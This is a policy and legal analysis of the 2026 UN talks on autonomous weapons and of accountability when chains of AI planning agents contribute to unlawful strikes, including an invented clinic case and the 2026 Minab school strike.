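The chair also distinguished, much as Directive 3000.09 does, between a formation that people have selected and a category within which the system chooses what to attack. Like the directive, his explanation gives little guidance on tanks that have scattered since a brigade selected their formation.

The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to the design and development of weapons. For AI agents, the reference to traceability might have been the most useful of these, since it could have required a record of how a target was added to the target list.

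The chair of the UN talks says the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But he had softened a related passage, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks. He thought it was difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so the new wording asked only that it "can be understood". A system might pass that test if its engineers understood it, even if the officer using it did not.

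The text also lacks two rules that the ICRC wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a requirement that autonomous weapons strike only objectives that are military by nature. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

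### The November 2026 review conference

Before the Geneva conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

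The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years and will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported, while the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

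Support for negotiations is much broader outside the consensus process. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the current framework. States used such a process for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW produces, but it might not bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

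### Do the wider declarations cover planning agents?

The UN General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons and military AI in separate resolutions. In Resolution 80/57, it asked the CCW's parties to complete their work on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Before that, in September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, covers military AI more generally and affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. These systems include planning agents, but the resolution creates no new duties.

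The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also take this broader approach. The first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, produced non-binding texts, and the Seoul text covers decision support as well as weapons. The United States and China declined to join the declaration from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays one commentator's view that Washington wanted to keep its freedom in areas such as battlefield decision-making, and that Beijing distrusted vague phrases such as "responsible use".

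| Text | Does it bind states? | Does it reach agents that do not fire weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 48, 51 and 57 | Yes, its parties; similar customary rules bind the others | Yes, through the duties of the people who use them in attacks |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Yes, its parties | Disputed; the case is strongest for agents that affect targeting |
| The CCW experts' text of September 2026 | No | Only as part of a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets by itself |
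| The CCW mandate of November 2026 | It binds nobody to new limits | Not unless the experts widen the subject |
| General Assembly Resolution 80/57 | No | No |
| General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | No | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM texts | No | Yes, in general terms |

The experts seem unlikely to use their two years to extend the CCW text to software that prepares target lists, because several states have just removed traceability from a text about weapons that fire by themselves. Governments that want limits on planning agents will probably have to start with their own weapons reviews and rules for targeting.

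## Who answers when a chain of agents contributes to unlawful harm?

No court can punish an AI agent, so when agents contribute to an unlawful strike, the people and organizations around them have to answer for it. They can be held responsible in four ways, each with its own test, and someone may be responsible under one test but not another. Lawyers have argued over all four since February 2026, when American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran.

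| Kind of accountability | Who answers | Main test | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A person | Did they commit or order a crime with the required state of mind, or fail to stop subordinates' crimes? | Prison |
| State | A country | Did someone acting for it break its international obligations? | Compensation, an apology, a duty to stop |
| Disciplinary or administrative | A service member or official | Did they neglect a duty or break a rule? | Reprimand, dismissal or court-martial |
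| Civil | A supplier | Did a faulty product or broken promise cause damage, and does a military exception apply? | Damages or a lost contract |

An invented case shows how the tests differ. A military database labels a building as a barracks. The soldiers left in 2021 and a clinic opened there in 2023, but nobody has checked the record since 2020. A retrieval agent passes on the label without its date, and a planning agent ranks the building sixth of 80 targets. A checking agent clears it because the coordinates match the record and the building is not on the list of protected sites. That list comes from the same database. An officer approves the strike after three minutes, and it kills 14 patients and staff.

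### Did anyone intend to attack a clinic?

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a hospital that is not a military objective. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

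The officer meant to destroy the building, but she believed it was a barracks. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. She would probably escape conviction even if her mistake was careless. If a new image had shown her ambulances outside and she had approved the strike anyway, the prosecution would have a much stronger case.

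Knowing that the software sometimes makes mistakes is probably not enough to satisfy Article 30. In 2014, the court's appeals judges interpreted the article as requiring virtual certainty that the consequence will follow. Suppose one recommended target in 200 is civilian. The officer can be 99.5 percent confident about any single target, but a general who approves 1,000 targets can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one strike will hit civilians. It is unsettled whether this statistical knowledge could ever be enough. Judges would probably require knowledge about a particular attack, because otherwise almost any large air campaign would make its commander a war criminal.

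Other courts have accepted less. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. An attacker is reckless if they know of a serious risk that the target is civilian and go ahead regardless. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026), Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. By that reasoning, the officer's three-minute approval would be much stronger evidence against her if she knew the database was full of old records.

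### Why is an agent not a subordinate?

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies when forces under a military commander's effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

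Civilian superiors are harder to convict than military commanders, because they must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), an analysis of the Minab strike, applies this stricter test to commanders generally, which makes a case against a military commander look harder than it is under Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

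But "should have known" only concerns the commander's knowledge. A subordinate must still have committed a crime, and the court tries only human beings. An agent has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, and nobody can report it for prosecution. If the agents caused the mistake and the officer honestly believed their output, no subordinate has committed a war crime for which the commander could answer under Article 28.

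The commander can therefore be liable only for his or her own conduct, such as ordering the strike or continuing to use the agents after learning that they kept recommending clinics as targets. The prosecution would also have to prove the state of mind that the crime requires. Nichols's advice to command agents as subordinates may help a headquarters organize its work, but it does not change the agents' legal status.

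Article 28 still covers the people who use agents. Suppose several officers approved targets they knew were clinics, expecting to blame the software. Their colonel, who should have known about this and did nothing, could be guilty just as if no agents had been involved.

### Discipline for carelessness

Military law can punish carelessness that does not amount to a war crime. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, prohibits dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. Just Security calls this the more realistic charge for Minab, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. It adds that Article 92 covers only uniformed service members. An employer would decide whether to discipline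 a civilian who manages the database or an engineer at the supplier.

In the clinic case, much depends on the headquarters' written procedures. If they required the officer to open an image less than a month old and she didn't, it is easy to say what she neglected. If they required her only to "review" each recommendation, and the display showed "cleared", her lawyer has a good answer to a charge of neglect.

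Administrative penalties are the most likely result, judging by two earlier mistakes. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

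### Can a state blame its software?

A victim's country does not have to identify the person who made the mistake to hold another state responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ, including the armed forces, to the state. Article 7 does so even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard these two as customary law. The United States is also a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

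When armed forces decide to run an agent and act on its output, its mistakes become part of their conduct, even though the agent is not a state organ. Under Article 8, the conduct of contractors who operate agents on the military's instructions also counts as the state's.

Attribution does not prove that the state broke a rule. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, so a state may comply with it and still destroy a clinic. The rule of distinction is more disputed. According to Just Security, it requires that the target actually be a military objective, but the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient. In the clinic case, the state would probably have violated the rule on either view, because a new image was easy to obtain and the record was years old.

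Making a state pay is much harder than proving its responsibility. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The court can hear such cases only if both states consent, usually through a treaty, and the United States has since ended one of the treaties on which Iran relied.

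### Can victims sue the supplier?

Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 also sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States*. Congress has barred claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and the judges extended that protection to the companies. Families of the clinic's patients would probably face the same obstacle in an American court.

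Suppliers also have the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The court ruled that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

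1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first condition could be hard for a company that sells agents to meet. A contract for "agentic capabilities" specifies very little, and the company may have designed the underlying model before the military became a customer. If the military replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, the company would also have to show which version was approved.

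Whether the company met the other two conditions depends on how the date disappeared. If the specification required the retrieval agent to pass on the date of every record, the software did not conform. If the specification did not mention dates, but the company's own tests had shown that the agent dropped them, the company needed to warn the government. The company would lose the defense if it failed either condition, though the combat exception might still protect it.

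The government can act against a supplier more easily than victims can. It can end the contract, or sue under the False Claims Act if the supplier obtained payment by lying about its tests. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) contrasts military AI with self-driving cars, whose makers have reason to be careful because they face regulators and courts. A supplier of targeting software has much less to fear from the people its product may harm.

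### What did each person know?

All four tests depend partly on what people knew and what they could have done. The table adds assumptions to the clinic case and lists the records an investigator would need.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data custodian | Thousands of records were overdue for review, though not that this one was wrong | Marked old records, or rechecked those on target lists | The record's edit history, the review backlog and any warnings |
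| Developer | The retrieval agent sometimes dropped dates | Blocked any target record without a date | Test results, fault reports and the version in use |
| Tester | The tests covered coordinates but not the age of the data | Planted an outdated record in a trial | The test plan, the results and any waiver |
| Approving officer | The label, the rank and the word "cleared" | Asked for the date or a new image | The exact screen she saw, what she opened and for how long |
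| State, through its senior officials | One officer had three minutes for each recommendation | Added reviewers, cut the number of targets or required new images | Staffing orders, deadlines and objections from subordinates |

The developer and the senior officials knew the most about the danger, although they knew nothing about the clinic. The officer was the last person who could have stopped the strike, but she knew the least about how the software worked. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person closest to an accident absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

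Good logs would protect the officer as well as expose her. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, investigators compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data and found that the aircraft had been climbing, not descending toward the ship as crew members had reported. Without the recording, the Navy could easily have blamed Aegis for the false reports.

Logs for a chain of agents should include the final recommendation, each agent's input and output, the data sources it used, its model version and every human approval. The outputs should be saved because a language model may answer differently when someone runs it again. Bo suggests audit trails based on blockchain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change to an entry is easy to detect. Such a trail cannot recover missing information, such as a date that nobody logged.

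Investigators could also test whether the missing date mattered by running the saved case 100 times with the date restored and counting how often the planning agent still ranked the clinic among its top targets. If it did so 95 times, the missing date hardly affected the ranking, and they should look harder at the checking agent and the officer. If it did so only five times, the retrieval agent's fault was probably decisive. The test would give fairly good evidence of cause, but only if the supplier had kept the old model.

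### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think there could be nobody to blame even if the records were perfect. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for its design and the operator for its use. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it works, so the maker and the operator may both be unable to predict its behavior. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

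Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He thinks fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death. The programmer may have warned the buyer about the machine's limits, and neither the programmer nor the commander controls its later choices. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

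His argument fits a weapon that chooses its own targets better than it fits the clinic case, where an officer made the final decision. A supporter could extend it by arguing that her approval was nominal, but that shifts attention to the people who gave her three minutes, and they had plenty of control.

One reply to Sparrow is that people remain responsible for deploying a machine they cannot predict. Someone who fires an inaccurate gun near a town has chosen to fire it, even though they cannot control where the shell lands. Sparrow argues that this comparison becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices itself. The reply is strong when the people in charge knew about the risk, as the developer did here. It is weaker if everyone tested carefully and the agents failed in a way that no expert would have expected.

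In that last situation, there may be no one to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that this does not necessarily make the weapon wrong, since even a bridge built to a high standard can collapse without anyone being at fault. They think it matters more whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate how companies design and build it.

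Others see the gap as a problem of proof and organization. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who caused the result, even though each acted freely. CSIS divides responsibility for a planning system among designers who set its access, commanders who define its use and institutions that establish oversight.

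A small calculation shows how much the organization can matter. Suppose 40 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and five people in turn each catch half of the errors that reach them, independently of one another. About one error gets through:

40 × 0.5⁵ = 1.25

If the last four people see only a summary that doesn't show the age of the data, they catch none of the errors, and all 20 get through. Each of the five may have worked as carefully as before. Whoever designed the summary is most responsible for the extra 19 errors, though that person may never have seen a target.

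For the agents the Pentagon has described, this second reply is more convincing than Matthias's gap. Each fault in the clinic case belongs to a person or an office, and better records would show which. A gap could still remain for behavior that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and more capable agents may behave in such ways more often. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling this gap with "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove fault. Victims would get compensation, but a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting.

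### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article is a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

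The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security, relying on reporting by The New York Times, says the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

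The officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In past conflicts, staffs had needed hours to prepare target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, leaving one of ten people at Central Command, which carried out the strike. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

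### What part did AI play?

According to the same officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Earlier, in March, Just Security had reported that officials thought an AI error unlikely, and Bo had judged that Claude was probably not the main cause. The later account does not directly contradict either view, because it faults people's reliance on Maven rather than a particular model output.

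The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The reporting also does not show that an agent chose which records to search or which checks to run, so Minab is only indirect evidence about agentic warfare. It is still a useful warning for designers of agents, because an old label passed through a fast process in which some people assumed the software would notice.

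An important question for liability is whether Maven could have alerted staff to the age of its data in February. Bo writes that such platforms have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had such a function and the staff did not set it up, the fault lies mainly with the military. If it had none, investigators would need to find out who led the staff to expect one.

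Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or any gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often form their own ideas of what such tools do. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. Such a check was therefore technically possible within months, though this does not show that the company had promised one earlier.

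### Was it a war crime?

A UN fact-finding mission concluded on September 17 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, quotes its finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. Just Security had concluded in March that the known facts fell well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute. The mission tested for recklessness and Just Security for intent, so they could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about whether there was a crime.

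They may not agree on the facts either. The mission says the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while Bloomberg's officials describe an outdated classification. Both accounts could be true, but the first would lead investigators to whoever assessed the new intelligence, and the second to whoever maintained the database. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

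The mission's report is not binding, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could become evidence in international courts. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the matter.

### Who can trace the error?

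Outsiders identified the missile from fragments and video, and dated the school's conversion from commercial satellite images, without access to any military computer. But they cannot find out who read the analyst's 2019 note, whether Maven displayed the age of the record, or what the officers who approved the target saw. In March, the Prindle Institute (2026) speculated that a series of small errors might make it hard to determine who was responsible. The Pentagon's investigators seem to have traced many of those errors, so the main obstacle left for the public is secrecy.

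Lawfare reported that the Pentagon appointed a general from outside the chain of command to lead the inquiry. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the military raised the inquiry to a "15-6" investigation, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for several months.

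In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. CNN found that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

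Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for the results to be made public, including any use of AI at each step, and for reparation and prosecutions where the evidence supports them. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give its final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of declaring the investigation finished.
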